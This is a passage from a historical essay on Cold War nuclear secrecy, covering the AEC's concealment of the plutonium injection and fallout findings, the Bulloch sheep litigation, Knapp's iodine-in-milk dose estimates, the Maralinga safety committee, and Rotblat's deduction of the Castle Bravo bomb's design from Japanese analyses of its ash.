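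In September, Albert Holland, the Commission's acting medical adviser, proposed much broader rules. According to ACHRE, he wanted to mark as Confidential all documents giving information on "known medical or public health hazards". He also wanted to classify the medical side of criticality accidents, which Feynman had gone to Oak Ridge to prevent. His rules would have let reviewers release a medical paper only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the Commission, so reviewers would have had to guess how readers might react.

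The Commission's practice was similar. Its declassification officers sent medical papers to the Insurance Branch and the public relations staff, and were still doing so in April 1949. When the Insurance Branch reviewed a paper on radiation and metals in February 1948, it thought that publication might make former employees more likely to file claims, but could not say that this would unfairly damage the Commission. It suggested consulting Holland. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) describes officials trying to suppress another study, which found that exposure standards for government workers had been too lax. They feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

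### Who could appeal

Researchers could ask the Commission to reconsider, and several did. Robert Stone, the Metallurgical Laboratory's wartime health director, asked in 1947 to publish his research. The Spokesman-Review's *Records Show AEC Hid Human Testing* recounts that the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, replied that its medical review board wanted all reports on human experiments to stay secret unless the experimenter was also the subject. Stone wrote again in September. The Commission's medical advisers heard his letter at their October meeting, and Wilson answered in November.

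Officials at Argonne, the laboratory near Chicago that grew out of the wartime one, also asked for the release of two plutonium reports. The heads of its biology and health divisions saw no danger to the national interest, but the Commission refused because the injections had not been given as treatment. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, had a different complaint about a chapter he wanted to publish. He argued that nothing in it was human experimentation unless measuring a man's height counted.

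The patients could not appeal because they did not know the reports existed. The Commission also did not have to convince anyone outside it. The general manager, his medical adviser and his review board all belonged to the organization that would have to defend a lawsuit.

The Commission's response to the ethical problem strengthened the case for secrecy. In April 1947 Wilson required that future experiments offer some hope of helping the patient, and that at least two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. In November he called for "informed consent in writing". As ACHRE explains, the Commission also used these conditions to decide which earlier experiments it could reveal. Seventeen of the plutonium injections preceded the letters and none of them met the conditions, so the patients the doctors had treated worst were the least likely to find out.

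In 1951, President Truman ordered officials to classify information only if national security required it. His order did not override other secrecy laws, and officials could still keep unclassified findings quiet. When the Air Force's surgeon general circulated conclusions about whole-body radiation that year, he explained that they were not classified but should not get general publicity. Some officials denied the experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation* describes one such denial, made in 1950 by a man named Thompson. Jonathan Moreno, a historian of medicine working with ACHRE, thought Thompson had been misinformed or was covering up.

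### When the facts about the injections came out

Langham and the Rochester doctors wrote a fuller plutonium report in 1950. The Commission marked it Confidential and limited its circulation, although plants used its findings to protect their workers. In 1971 Patricia Durbin, a researcher who wanted to follow up the patients, persuaded officials to downgrade it to "Official Use Only." Specialists already knew something of the experiments by then, because Langham had mentioned fifteen subjects at an unclassified conference in 1956.

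People could know about an experiment without knowing who had been in it. When the Commission followed up the cases in 1973, officials examined two surviving patients without telling them why. Officials told the relatives of dead patients that the work concerned past medical treatment, and had one body exhumed that year. The Commission held its own inquiry in 1974, and later investigators learned much of what they know about consent from its interviews.

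In 1986 a House subcommittee used Energy Department documents to describe the experiments in its report *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*. The experiments did not attract lasting attention until November 1993, when the Albuquerque Tribune published a series about people the records had identified only by code numbers. According to IPPNW (2023), an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary discussed the articles at a press conference on 7 December. She acknowledged that the injections and other experiments had involved 600 to 800 people, and promised to release documents. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) the following month.

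### The Green Run

Officials had a stronger security argument for hiding the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive gas from Hanford on the night of 2 December 1949. The Air Force had been responsible since 1947 for detecting Soviet nuclear activity from a distance. According to ACHRE, it had learned from American tests in 1948 that the best method was to collect radioactive debris from the air. After the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, the Air Force wanted to practise finding a plutonium plant by the gases it gave off. It thought Soviet engineers in a hurry might be processing fresh fuel.

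Hanford normally left used reactor fuel to cool for about three months before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, and by then almost all the iodine-131 had decayed. For the Green Run, operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still had a quarter of its iodine-131. They also bypassed equipment that would have removed much of the iodine from the exhaust. Most estimates of the release are between 7,000 and 12,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with around 20 from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The weather was worse than the planners had wanted, and iodine settled on the surrounding towns and pastures, but nobody advised parents to stop giving their children local milk.

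Residents learned about the Green Run more than 36 years later. In February 1986 the Energy Department released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations in response to requests from activists. Reporters and residents found references to the Green Run in these pages, according to ACHRE. The Nuclear Museum's *Environmental Studies* credits Karen Dorn Steele, a Spokane journalist, with connecting people's unexplained illnesses to the Green Run and other releases from the plant. In 1991, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the Air Force declassified further passages, one of which mentioned "previous tests".

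The 19,000 pages also described Hanford's routine operations, which had released several hundred thousand curies of iodine-131 in the plant's first few years. The Green Run accounted for perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the total. ACHRE thought it unlikely that the deliberate releases for which researchers had reconstructed doses had, on their own, directly harmed members of the public. An intelligence purpose could explain some of the secrecy around the Green Run, but not why neighbours heard nothing for four decades about the much larger releases from ordinary production. Officials could have warned people about contaminated milk without publishing a figure for total iodine, which might have helped a foreign analyst estimate plutonium output.

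### What ACHRE made of the officials' motives

Officials had some legitimate secrets to protect. The word "plutonium" was secret until August 1945, and medical papers often mentioned classified materials or processes. The Green Run data could have shown the Soviet Union what American aircraft were able to detect. ACHRE accepted that some secrecy was justified in many cases, but it criticized officials for rarely considering when secrecy would end and for keeping too few records to tell exposed people later what had happened to them. It also concluded that security might have justified hiding the name of an injected substance, but not injecting patients without their knowledge.

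ACHRE recommended a personal apology and financial compensation for subjects or their next of kin in cases where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability, and so kept people from seeking redress. The recommendation applied whether or not the subject had suffered physical harm.

Fear of public opinion is harder to judge, because officials may have sincerely believed that it was a security matter and that the Soviet Union would benefit if frightened voters turned against the weapons programme. ACHRE allowed that Haywood and others might have reasoned this way. But the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any hazard secret, and the more serious the hazard, the stronger the justification would be. In the 1950s the Commission secretly collected bones from dead adults and stillborn babies to measure strontium-90 from fallout, and used cover stories to get them.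 ACHRE easily found documents giving public relations as a reason for the secrecy, but had trouble finding any that gave a security reason, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995.

Some officials worried that people would panic over risks that might turn out to be small. Nobody knew exactly what low doses of radiation did over a lifetime, but that uncertainty was also a reason to let other scientists examine the data. Officials tried to suppress at least one study because it suggested that the standards were too weak. ACHRE suspected that past secrecy was partly to blame for the public's continuing confusion about radiation and its doubts about government assurances.

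ACHRE thought the greatest harm from the experiments and deliberate releases might be the distrust they created. For the uranium miners, whom it also investigated, the greatest harm was lung cancer, which killed at least several hundred of them. Government researchers studied these men while knowing that the air in the mines contained dangerous amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. The government neither required mine owners to ventilate the mines properly nor adequately warned the miners.

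## Weapons testers as judges of their own fallout: Nevada and Maralinga

The Atomic Energy Commission could keep its medical reports secret because few people knew they existed, but people many miles away saw the flashes from the bombs it began exploding in Nevada in January 1951. The Commission still controlled most of what anyone could find out about the fallout. It ran the tests, set the exposure limits, organized the monitoring and reassured the public. British weapons designers held a similar position in Australia in the 1950s. The Australian government appointed a committee of scientists to check on them but let Britain approve the members.

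### The Commission's two jobs

The arrangement had practical advantages. Monitors needed to know when a bomb would go off and where the wind would take the cloud, and the Commission employed many of the people who understood fallout. But a stricter exposure limit could delay tests, and a finding of harm could lead to claims for damages. The same officials dealt with both exposure limits and evidence of harm. Nathan Woodruff, who directed the Commission's Division of Operational Safety, discussed radiation guides for weapons tests in a memorandum of 11 January 1963 to A. R. Luedecke. Five months later he was judging a colleague's study that suggested past tests had given small children very large doses.

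The choice of what to measure also affected how serious the fallout looked. Monitors mostly recorded gamma radiation reaching people from outside the body. *Comments on "Environmental and Genetic Factors"*, an undated document in the Commission's files, put the total exposure in the worst-affected parts of Utah at two to four roentgens since 1951, most of it from a few months in 1953. That figure left out any fallout people had swallowed. The guideline for normal nuclear operations in those years was 1.5 roentgens a year, so by that measure some people had received too much, but not alarmingly so.

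### The sheep deaths of 1953

In the spring of 1953 the Commission exploded eleven bombs in Nevada, several of them on 300-foot towers. The Deseret News article *AEC concealed cause of sheep deaths* attributes much of the fallout to the towers, because the explosions vaporized soil and steel. Utah ranchers had sheep on winter pasture nearby. The brothers Kern and McRae Bulloch were tending a herd northeast of the test site, and Kern later described the morning of one of the largest explosions. Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States* reproduces his account.

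That season many sheep developed sores and died, and ewes gave birth to weak lambs that soon died. The ranchers eventually filed claims for 4,390 animals. Two of the government veterinarians who examined the herds, Veenstra and Thompsett, at first thought radiation had contributed to the injuries. In its report, the Commission nevertheless denied any connection between radiation and the losses.

The Commission had some evidence for this conclusion, and Judge Seth summarized that evidence in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). Three scientists, Comar, Rust and Trum, analysed the animals' organs, bones and blood and found no sign of radiation injury. The University of Utah's medical school found that the sheep had been exposed but had suffered no acute effects. Commission scientists at Hanford had been feeding radioactive iodine to sheep since 1949. One of them, Leo Bustad, compared his animals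 with the ranchers' and reported that the Utah sheep showed none of the radiation damage he had seen in the experiments.

The ranchers sued in 1955, and Judge A. Sherman Christensen tried the case without a jury the following year. According to the later district court opinion in *Bulloch v. United States*, he in effect found the government negligent. The Commission had not tried to find out where the sheep were and had not warned the herders, although it gave makers of photographic film advance notice of fallout. But the ranchers lost because Christensen accepted the experts' view that cold weather, malnutrition and common diseases had killed the sheep. A judge could assess negligence without specialist help, but to prove the cause of death the ranchers had to overcome the Commission's scientists.

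### Bulloch reopened

Congress held hearings on the tests in 1979, and in 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout. The ranchers went back to court in 1981. On 4 August 1982 Christensen, the same judge, ruled that the government had "perpetrated a fraud upon the court" in the first trial and ordered a new one, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported.

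One of Christensen's reasons was the wording of two written answers the government had given before the first trial. The ranchers' lawyers had asked whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with the Commission's report. The government replied that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". Asked whether anyone had concluded that fallout was a possible cause, it again limited its answer to what people "now" concluded. He thought the answers had misled the ranchers into believing that the veterinarians had all changed their minds, and had discouraged the lawyers from pursuing the original opinions. Veenstra testified at the 1982 hearing that he had never changed his opinion.

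Christensen also objected to Bustad's comparison. At Hanford, ewes that ate radioactive iodine developed underactive thyroids, and their lambs were weak and soon died. The Utah ewes had normal thyroids, but many of their lambs were also weak and died young. Bustad's comparison did not mention this similarity, though its footnotes cited the report on the Hanford lambs. Bustad and Trum agreed in 1982 that the information would have mattered to the ranchers' case. They said that the Commission already had the lamb report and that including it would have confused the court.

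In 1985 a federal appeals court overturned Christensen's ruling by five votes to two. Seth, writing for the majority, found no proof of any fraud. The ranchers had received the government's data and the veterinarians' successive reports before the first trial, and had even called one of the veterinarians, Holmes, as their own witness. Seth thought they had also failed to explain why they waited 25 years. He also held that fraud on a court means corrupting the court itself, so false statements between the two sides do not qualify.

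Judge McKay, dissenting from Seth's opinion, argued that Christensen was the right person to decide whom to believe because he had watched the witnesses at both hearings. McKay thought the issue was whether the government had tried to make the lamb report harder to find, and that it was irrelevant whether more careful lawyers could have found it in the footnotes. He quoted Christensen's observation that in the 1950s the Commission and its associates had "a virtual monopoly of knowledge".

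The majority had a good point about access, since the lamb data were public by 1953. But the ranchers needed experts to tell them which data were important, and most of those experts worked for the Commission. The government's answers look deliberately evasive, because it is hard to see an innocent reason for using "now" in both. It is less clear whether its lawyers were hiding a case they knew to be sound or one they believed to be weak.

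The cause of the sheep deaths is still uncertain. Two points count against fallout: the losses began before the shot called Harry dropped heavy fallout on southern Utah on 19 May, and nobody presented evidence that the herders' dogs or horses had fallen ill. The evidence from the lambs and the veterinarians' first opinions support fallout as the cause. No physical evidence survives, and the ranchers' main witness in the 1980s conceded that further study would achieve nothing. In 1990 the House Judiciary Committee removed the ranchers from a bill to compensate fallout victims. Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) reported that the bill's sponsor said Congress simply did not want to deal with the sheep.

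### Knapp's estimate of the dose from milk

That witness was Harold Knapp, who had worked in the Commission's own Fallout Studies Branch in the early 1960s. He sent a first report on radioactive iodine to Charles L. Dunham, head of the Division of Biology and Medicine, with a memorandum dated 13 September 1962. That memorandum was for "official use only", as was Dunham's memorandum to Knapp of 24 October about children's thyroid doses.

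Knapp wanted to know how much iodine-131 children had absorbed in the early 1950s. Nobody had measured it in milk after the 1953 tests, and it had long since decayed. But monitors had recorded gamma radiation over the pastures that year, and in the summer of 1962 they measured both gamma radiation and iodine in milk after new tests. Knapp could therefore calculate the ratio of iodine in milk to gamma radiation from the 1962 figures and apply it to the 1953 gamma readings.

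In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (1963), Knapp started from the gamma dose rate three feet above open ground 24 hours after the explosion. He adjusted readings taken at other times using the standard rule that radiation from fresh fission products falls in inverse proportion to time raised to the power 1.2. He found that iodine in milk peaked about four days after the fallout landed, at 25,000 to 100,000 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) a litre for each milliroentgen an hour in the 24-hour dose rate. The level then halved every four to five and a half days.

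He converted the milk figures into a dose by assuming that an infant drank a litre a day and that 30 per cent of the iodine reached the thyroid. An infant's thyroid weighs only about two grams, so the energy from the iodine is concentrated in very little tissue. On these assumptions, each milliroentgen an hour over the pasture corresponded to a thyroid dose of 3.6 to 18 rads.

Thirty-six hours after the Harry test, monitors measured 16 milliroentgens an hour in the dairy country around St. George, Utah, about 125 miles from the explosion. Knapp corrected this to 27 milliroentgens an hour at 24 hours after the test. From that figure he estimated that the milk would have peaked at between 675,000 and 2.7 million picocuries a litre, and that infants' thyroids would have received 76 to 380 rads, though his own conversion factors give about 97 to 486 rads. Officials later cited a range of 120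 to 440 rads from his work.

More importantly, Knapp calculated that iodine in fresh local milk could give a child's thyroid 50 to 250 times as much radiation as fallout on the ground. A child could therefore receive a dangerous dose even where gamma readings seemed reassuring. He also found that monitors had reached some isolated family cows too late or missed them altogether. The highest official milk reading after one 1962 test was 9,000 picocuries a litre, but evidence suggested that milk in a few rural areas east of Salt Lake City had reached 200,000 or more.

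The estimate had obvious weaknesses. Knapp had good data from only a handful of places, and the ratio of iodine to gamma radiation varied almost fourfold between two Nevada towns. Rain, the type of bomb and the cows' other feed could all change it. He acknowledged these problems, and asked for better measurements and for university scientists to get more notice of tests.

### The review of Knapp's study

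Knapp submitted a fuller version in June 1963. Gordon Dunning, deputy to Nathan H. Woodruff, sent Woodruff 18 pages of objections in a memorandum of 14 June 1963. Woodruff first passed on only the technical comments. Three days later, he sent the whole memorandum and endorsed all of it in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (1963), so some of Dunning's objections were presumably not technical. By the time Knapp (1963) replied on 27 June, he was writing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization at the Pentagon.

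The Commission had a special committee review the paper. Wright Langham of Los Alamos, who had worked on the plutonium injections, chaired the committee. Its members included Cyril Comar, one of the scientists who had found no radiation injury in the Utah sheep. Both men were well qualified, but the Commission was using people from its own circle to judge whether it had missed a hazard. The comments in its files describe the result only as "a critical appraisal", which could mean either a careful review or a rejection.

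The Commission did not suppress the study, which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed as a Commission report in *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963), the record of hearings that August. The study filled 161 pages. Other researchers could then use its method, and *Iodine-131 Fallout in Milk*, a note in *Nature*, extended it to calculate thyroid doses.

By then other scientists had reached similar conclusions. A citizens' committee in St. Louis estimated that infants in St. George had received 100 to 700 rads from Harry. Charles Mays, a Utah scientist, used a less reliable method based on radioactivity in the air and got 68 rads, uncertain by a factor of four. A 1966 exchange between Mays and Holland, chief of the Fallout Studies Branch, included an estimate of about 50 rads for Salt Lake City children who drank local milk between 1952 and 1955 (Holland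 1966).

The National Cancer Institute, which did not test weapons, published a much larger reconstruction in 1997, about fourteen years after Congress ordered it. It estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had given the average American a thyroid dose of about 2 rads. In the worst-affected counties, some as far away as Idaho and Montana, the average was between 5 and 16 rads, and young children received several times the average for their area. These figures support Knapp's main point, that milk was the most important source of the dose to children's thyroids. They cannot confirm his range for St. George, because he was estimating the dose to infants who drank fresh milk from one heavily contaminated district. Later estimates of the thyroid cancers that the iodine would cause over people's lifetimes ranged from about 11,000 to 212,000, with a central figure of 49,000. The range is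 wide because researchers were unsure of both the doses and the risk per rad.

Test officials did not measure iodine in milk in 1953. This may have been an honest mistake, since they were used to thinking about external radiation. Ignorance is only a partial excuse, because the Commission's scientists at Hanford were feeding radioactive iodine to sheep that same year. Nobody seems to have decided to hide the milk doses at the time, since nobody had calculated them.

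Officials' motives are easier to see in 1965, when the Public Health Service wanted to examine the teeth and thyroids of about 2,000 schoolchildren in southern Utah. In *PHS Studies in Utah* (1965), Dunning recorded that he and Dunham had considered trying to stop the study but decided that this might do the Commission more harm than good. He suggested that staff point out the study's flaws, in the hope of "averting a potential fallout scare". Some of his criticism was reasonable, because 2,000 children were probably too few to show a small effect. But he was also worried about publicity, and a larger study would have worried him more.

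### Choosing Australia's safety committee

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952, and later built a permanent test site at Maralinga in South Australia. Britain's Atomic Weapons Research Establishment designed the bombs and, according to its present-day successor, AWE, also directed radiation safety and processed the badges that recorded people's doses. Australian scientists at the first test did not have enough information to tell their government whether it was safe.

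In 1955 Australia set up the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee to examine British safety plans and advise Prime Minister Robert Menzies. Menzies wanted members whom the public would accept as "guardians of the public interest" and who had no stake in the success of the tests. The Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia (1985) used official files to trace how the committee was chosen. Australian officials sent the proposed names to London before approaching the candidates. Britain raised no objection but insisted on full security checks, partly to protect its access to American nuclear secrets. The committee also needed British approval to bring in anyone else.

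Mark Oliphant, one of Australia's best-known nuclear physicists, was not on the list. William Penney, who led the British bomb programme, later testified that he had been told Oliphant was a security risk but did not believe it. Ernest Titterton, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped with the earlier British tests, became a member. His experience made him useful but also gave him the kind of interest Menzies had wanted to avoid.

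The committee could veto a major test, but the British officer commanding the 1956 tests at the Monte Bello Islands did not know this until its members arrived. Britain did not tell them how much nuclear material the bombs contained or show them the assembled weapons, so they could not check the predicted size of the explosions. The Royal Commission observed that the Australians could get answers only if they already knew what to ask. Penney advised a colleague to make only "minor concessions" to their requests. He had also proposed withholding fallout samples from Australia until some of the revealing short-lived isotopes had decayed.

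### Marston's animal thyroids

Hedley Marston, a biochemist at Australia's national research organization, began collecting thyroids from grazing animals in March 1956. Sheep thyroids normally gave about 50 counts per 100 seconds on his instruments. After the first Monte Bello test that year some gave 800, and after the second some gave between 8,000 and 24,000. The safety committee told Menzies that all contamination of the mainland was "near the low limit of detection".

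Marston's readings contradicted that statement, but they did not show that anyone had received a dangerous dose. British scientists calculated that even 34,000 counts corresponded to 0.03 per cent of the permissible dose. Marston accepted that the iodine itself was not a serious hazard, but he worried that strontium-90, which he had not measured, was getting into food in the same way. He was also partly wrong, because scientists now know that the two elements behave differently and that iodine in milk was the greater danger from these tests.

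Later that year, Marston's equipment detected the cloud from a Maralinga test passing over Adelaide. When he tried to publish his results, Penney insisted on removing two graphs of the gamma radiation from the fallout. The graphs posed a real security risk, because scientists could use fallout to work out a bomb's design, as they had after the American Castle Bravo test in 1954. Penney wrote that he did not want to stop Marston from commenting on health or reporting fallout over Adelaide. But officials could not explain the technical reason to Marston, and one of his superiors predicted that he would assume they were trying to hide the Adelaide fallout.

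Marston agreed to the cuts. *The Accumulation of Radioactive Iodine in the Thyroids of Grazing Animals* (Marston, 1958) reported his iodine results, including up to 830 billionths of a curie in cattle thyroids. The safety committee, which had objected to his criticism of its honesty, wrote a reply attacking his claims about strontium. Marston wrote an answer, but both sides withdrew their papers after a member of the journal's editorial board warned about how the press might present the dispute.

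The Royal Commission concluded that nobody had suppressed Marston's iodine results, though it called the committee's treatment of him "very high-handed". Green Left's *Atomic fallout and the corruption of science* is harsher, arguing that the committee's chairman, Leslie Martin, was almost certainly lying about the thyroid findings, or that his subordinates had lied to him, in which case he might have repeated a false report in good faith. The published data rule out suppression of the main results but do not show what Martin knew.

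### The Royal Commission's judgment

McClelland, Fitch and Jonas (1985) concluded in *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* that the committee had too little information to advise properly on the 1956 Monte Bello tests but enough for the two later series at Maralinga. They also found that it had sometimes been deceitful and had allowed unsafe firings. They called the trust between "the watchers and the watched" dangerous because the committee should have demanded more than British assurances.

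The evidence of concealment was strongest for the "minor trials", experiments in which British scientists burned or blew up weapon materials without a full nuclear explosion. The committee had no veto over these. One series, Vixen B, scattered or buried about 22 kilograms of plutonium at Maralinga between 1960 and 1963. In discussions between Titterton and British officials, these experiments were described as producing no fission energy, but they did release some, though less than the conventional explosives. Titterton had already recommended one year's trials to the government, apparently without consulting the rest of the committee. McClelland and colleagues concluded that he was willing to hide information from the government and his fellow members to help the British, and called him "their man". Australia got better information only after defence officials questioned the Vixen B plans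 and more departments had to approve the trials.

Titterton's reputation is still in dispute, and Roff (2023) asks whether the inquiry treated him fairly. Some of the inquiry's other findings were favourable to the testers. It found that radiation protection was generally good and that servicemen had not received large doses, according to *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*, a December 1985 newspaper article. Britain's power to approve the committee's members is much better documented than Titterton's reasons for his actions. He may have sincerely believed that the trials were safe and that his colleagues did not need the details, but it was their job to decide that.

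## How outside scientists worked out the Bravo bomb from its ash

Penney had good reason to worry about Marston's graphs, because in 1954 and 1955 scientists with no access to American secrets had worked out the basic structure of a hydrogen bomb from ash that fell on a Japanese fishing boat. The bomb was Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. American officials would not tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash, so chemists in Japan analysed it. A physicist in London saw their results and understood what kind of bomb could have produced the ash.

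### The explosion at Bikini

Bravo was the first American hydrogen bomb to use dry fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The highest predicted yield was 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT (Wellerstein, *Castle Bravo revisited*, 2013). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Exactly how the designers had miscalculated was still classified sixty years later (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014).

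The planners were also wrong about the fallout. As Wellerstein explains in Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), they expected such a large, hot cloud to carry its debris into the stratosphere, where most of the radioactivity would decay over weeks or months. But the bomb stood on a coral reef, and coral shatters easily into pieces heavy enough to fall back quickly, while still intensely radioactive. The planners could have learned this in 1952, when they exploded a similar device called Mike on another reef, but Mike's fallout blew out over open sea, and the monitors seem to have taken readings only on islands.

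Bravo's fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. American forces evacuated 28 of their own servicemen and 236 Marshall Islanders, but the people of Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, waited two days. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Department, puts the number of overexposed residents at about 665, so several hundred must have stayed where they were. The task force kept thorough records, partly to protect the government from "unwarranted legal claims". Groves had given much the same reason for continuing to measure radiation after the Trinity test.

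The *Lucky Dragon*, a tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was about 87 miles east of Bikini. The crew saw a flash in the west before dawn, and later a gritty white dust fell on the deck for hours. Some of the men tasted it, and others wrapped samples in paper as mementos. By the time they reached their home port of Yaizu on 14 March, they had burns and their hair was falling out.

The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. According to the National Security Archive, the US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. Nobody had warned the crew about the test, and American radar and patrol planes had not spotted them.

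### What Strauss said in March 1954

The Commission's first announcement described "a routine atomic test" and said that the evacuated islanders had no burns. A US marine on Kwajalein, where the Navy took them, had written home that they did. Laurents (1954) pointed out in *Experiment in Annihilation* that the announcement also described the exposure as unexpected but the evacuation as "according to plans". Laurents was a pseudonym that Harold Shapiro used because he feared reprisals. He relied mainly on newspapers.

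Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, gave a fuller account at a press conference on 31 March, after returning from the Pacific. Reading from *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, he said that he could release only what "would not compromise" national security and that the testing had never been out of control. He suggested that caustic coral had burned the fishermen, that their boat must have entered the danger area, and that their blood counts matched those of American weather staff who were fit for duty.

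The Commission's medical division was much less confident by May. Urine samples showed that the fishermen had taken radioactive material into their bodies, and some had so few white blood cells that it was "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". Officials gave this assessment to the congressional committee on atomic energy and asked the committee to keep it confidential. Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that aggressive treatment by his doctors may have contributed to his death, in addition to radiation.

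Strauss also said that American tests had affected no fish except those aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. The US embassy in Tokyo said that ocean currents would make any radioactivity harmless within a few miles. Japan sent 22 scientists to check. Distillations reports that they found strongly radioactive water 350 miles from the test site and traced radioactive isotopes from plankton to small fish and then to tuna. That summer an American cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

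The Japanese doctors had asked only for a list of the radioactive elements in the ash, because knowing which ones the men had swallowed or inhaled might help with their treatment. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka who had studied radiochemistry at Columbia University, wrote to the Commission for the same information and received no reply. American specialists withheld the ash's composition for security reasons. Merril Eisenbud, the Commission's health and safety chief, meanwhile complained that the Japanese would give him only small portions of the ash.

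Japan had no law on atomic secrecy, so its scientists were free to publish what they found. Even if the Commission refused to answer letters, the scientists could study the dust on a boat in Yaizu, which the Commission had no power to classify.

### What uranium-237 revealed

Japanese chemists, including Kenjiro Kimura at the University of Tokyo, identified many fission products in the ash. These were unsurprising because every hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger, but the chemists also found uranium-237, which was unexpected. *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure caused by the Bikini* (Yamazaki, 2013) traces how this finding and the rest of the Japanese data reached Europe.

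Uranium-237 has a half-life of just under seven days, so the bomb must have made what the chemists found. About a quarter of it was left when the boat docked, and after a few months they would have had almost nothing to measure.

When a slow neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-238, the common isotope, the nucleus may absorb it and become uranium-239. A much faster neutron can instead knock two neutrons out, leaving uranium-237 (238 + 1 − 2 = 237). This takes a neutron with at least about 6 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). Fission neutrons average about 2 million electronvolts, and only a few reach 6 million, but the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons of about 14 million. A large amount of uranium-237 was therefore good evidence that fusion neutrons had struck uranium-238.

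Scientists could not tell from the isotope alone how much uranium-238 the bomb contained or how much of it had split. Uranium near the fusion fuel might have produced the same isotope without contributing much energy. The findings reached the Japanese newspapers in the spring of 1954, and some speculated that the Americans had built a bomb specially to spread radiation. To choose between these explanations, scientists had to estimate the total amount of radioactive material.

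### From Yaizu to Liège

Nishiwaki had collected many of the necessary measurements. In March he took his radiation meter to the Osaka fish market, where ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute. Tuna from the *Lucky Dragon* gave up to 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. He took the night train to Yaizu, measured the radiation from the boat and its crew, and gathered some of the remaining dust.

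From July to November 1954, Nishiwaki and his American wife Jane toured at least nine European countries, lecturing on the Japanese findings. Groups in the Osaka area that opposed the hydrogen bomb helped pay for the trip. At the end of August, at a radiobiology conference in Liège, Belgium, Nishiwaki met Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who lived in London and had left the Manhattan Project during the war. Nishiwaki gave him a memorandum on the ash.

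Rotblat could use the amount of radioactive material to estimate how much of the explosion had come from fission. Each kiloton of fission energy leaves about the same quantity of fission products, while fusion leaves hardly any. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had said it would get most of its energy from fusion, making it cleaner for its power than the bombs dropped on Japan. If they were right, Bravo's ash should have contained few fission products beyond those from the small fission bomb that set it off.

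The Japanese figures implied far more fission than the trigger could have produced. Uranium-238 was the obvious candidate for the rest, because the ash contained uranium-237, which forms when fusion neutrons strike uranium-238, and those neutrons also have enough energy to split uranium-238 nuclei. Rotblat concluded that the designers had surrounded the fusion stage with ordinary uranium. He published the argument in the *Atomic Scientists' Journal* in 1955, describing the weapon as a "fission-fusion-fission bomb".

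Yamazaki credits Rotblat with working this out first. His estimate must have been rough, since he was extrapolating from ash on one deck to a cloud that covered thousands of square miles, and fallout is very uneven. But he was right about the bomb's structure. According to Wellerstein, fission supplied 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb of 1961 had no final uranium stage and got only about 1.5 megatons from fission, so it made roughly a seventh as many fission products as Bravo despite being more than three times as powerful. Designers could evidently build a very large bomb without so much fallout. The public already knew that Bravo had produced heavy fallout, but Rotblat's work showed that much of it came from a design choice.

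Rotblat told the philosopher Bertrand Russell what he had found. Russell broadcast an appeal on BBC radio that Christmas, and in 1955 drafted the manifesto on nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death.

### Lapp's estimate and the decay rule

Ralph Lapp, another physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was more interested in how much land such a bomb would contaminate. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that some of the project's veterans had founded, he estimated that a 15-megaton bomb exploded near the ground would contaminate 4,000 square miles, mostly downwind, and that everyone there would receive a "serious to lethal dose" in the first day. Time's *How Fatal Is the Fall-Out* reported the estimate late in 1954, along with Lapp's warning that fifty such bombs could cover the whole north-eastern United States. Fifty such areas total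 200,000 square miles, somewhat more than the north-eastern states occupy, so his warning follows from his estimate if the areas hardly overlap.

In another *Bulletin* passage, which a magazine reprinted as *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, Lapp compared the area affected by Bravo's fallout with the areas hit by earlier weapons. The Hiroshima bomb had struck about 7 square miles, and the blast and heat of the 1952 device had covered 300. He considered the fallout the next great jump.

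Anyone trying to estimate doses could use the decay rule that Knapp later applied to Nevada fallout. The Commission had published the rule in a handbook, *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, in 1950. If R1 is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is:

R(t) = R1 × t^−1.2

Radiation falls to about a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, and to about 2 per cent after a day. Adding up the rate from the hour when fallout arrives (t1) to the hour when a person leaves (t2) gives the total dose:

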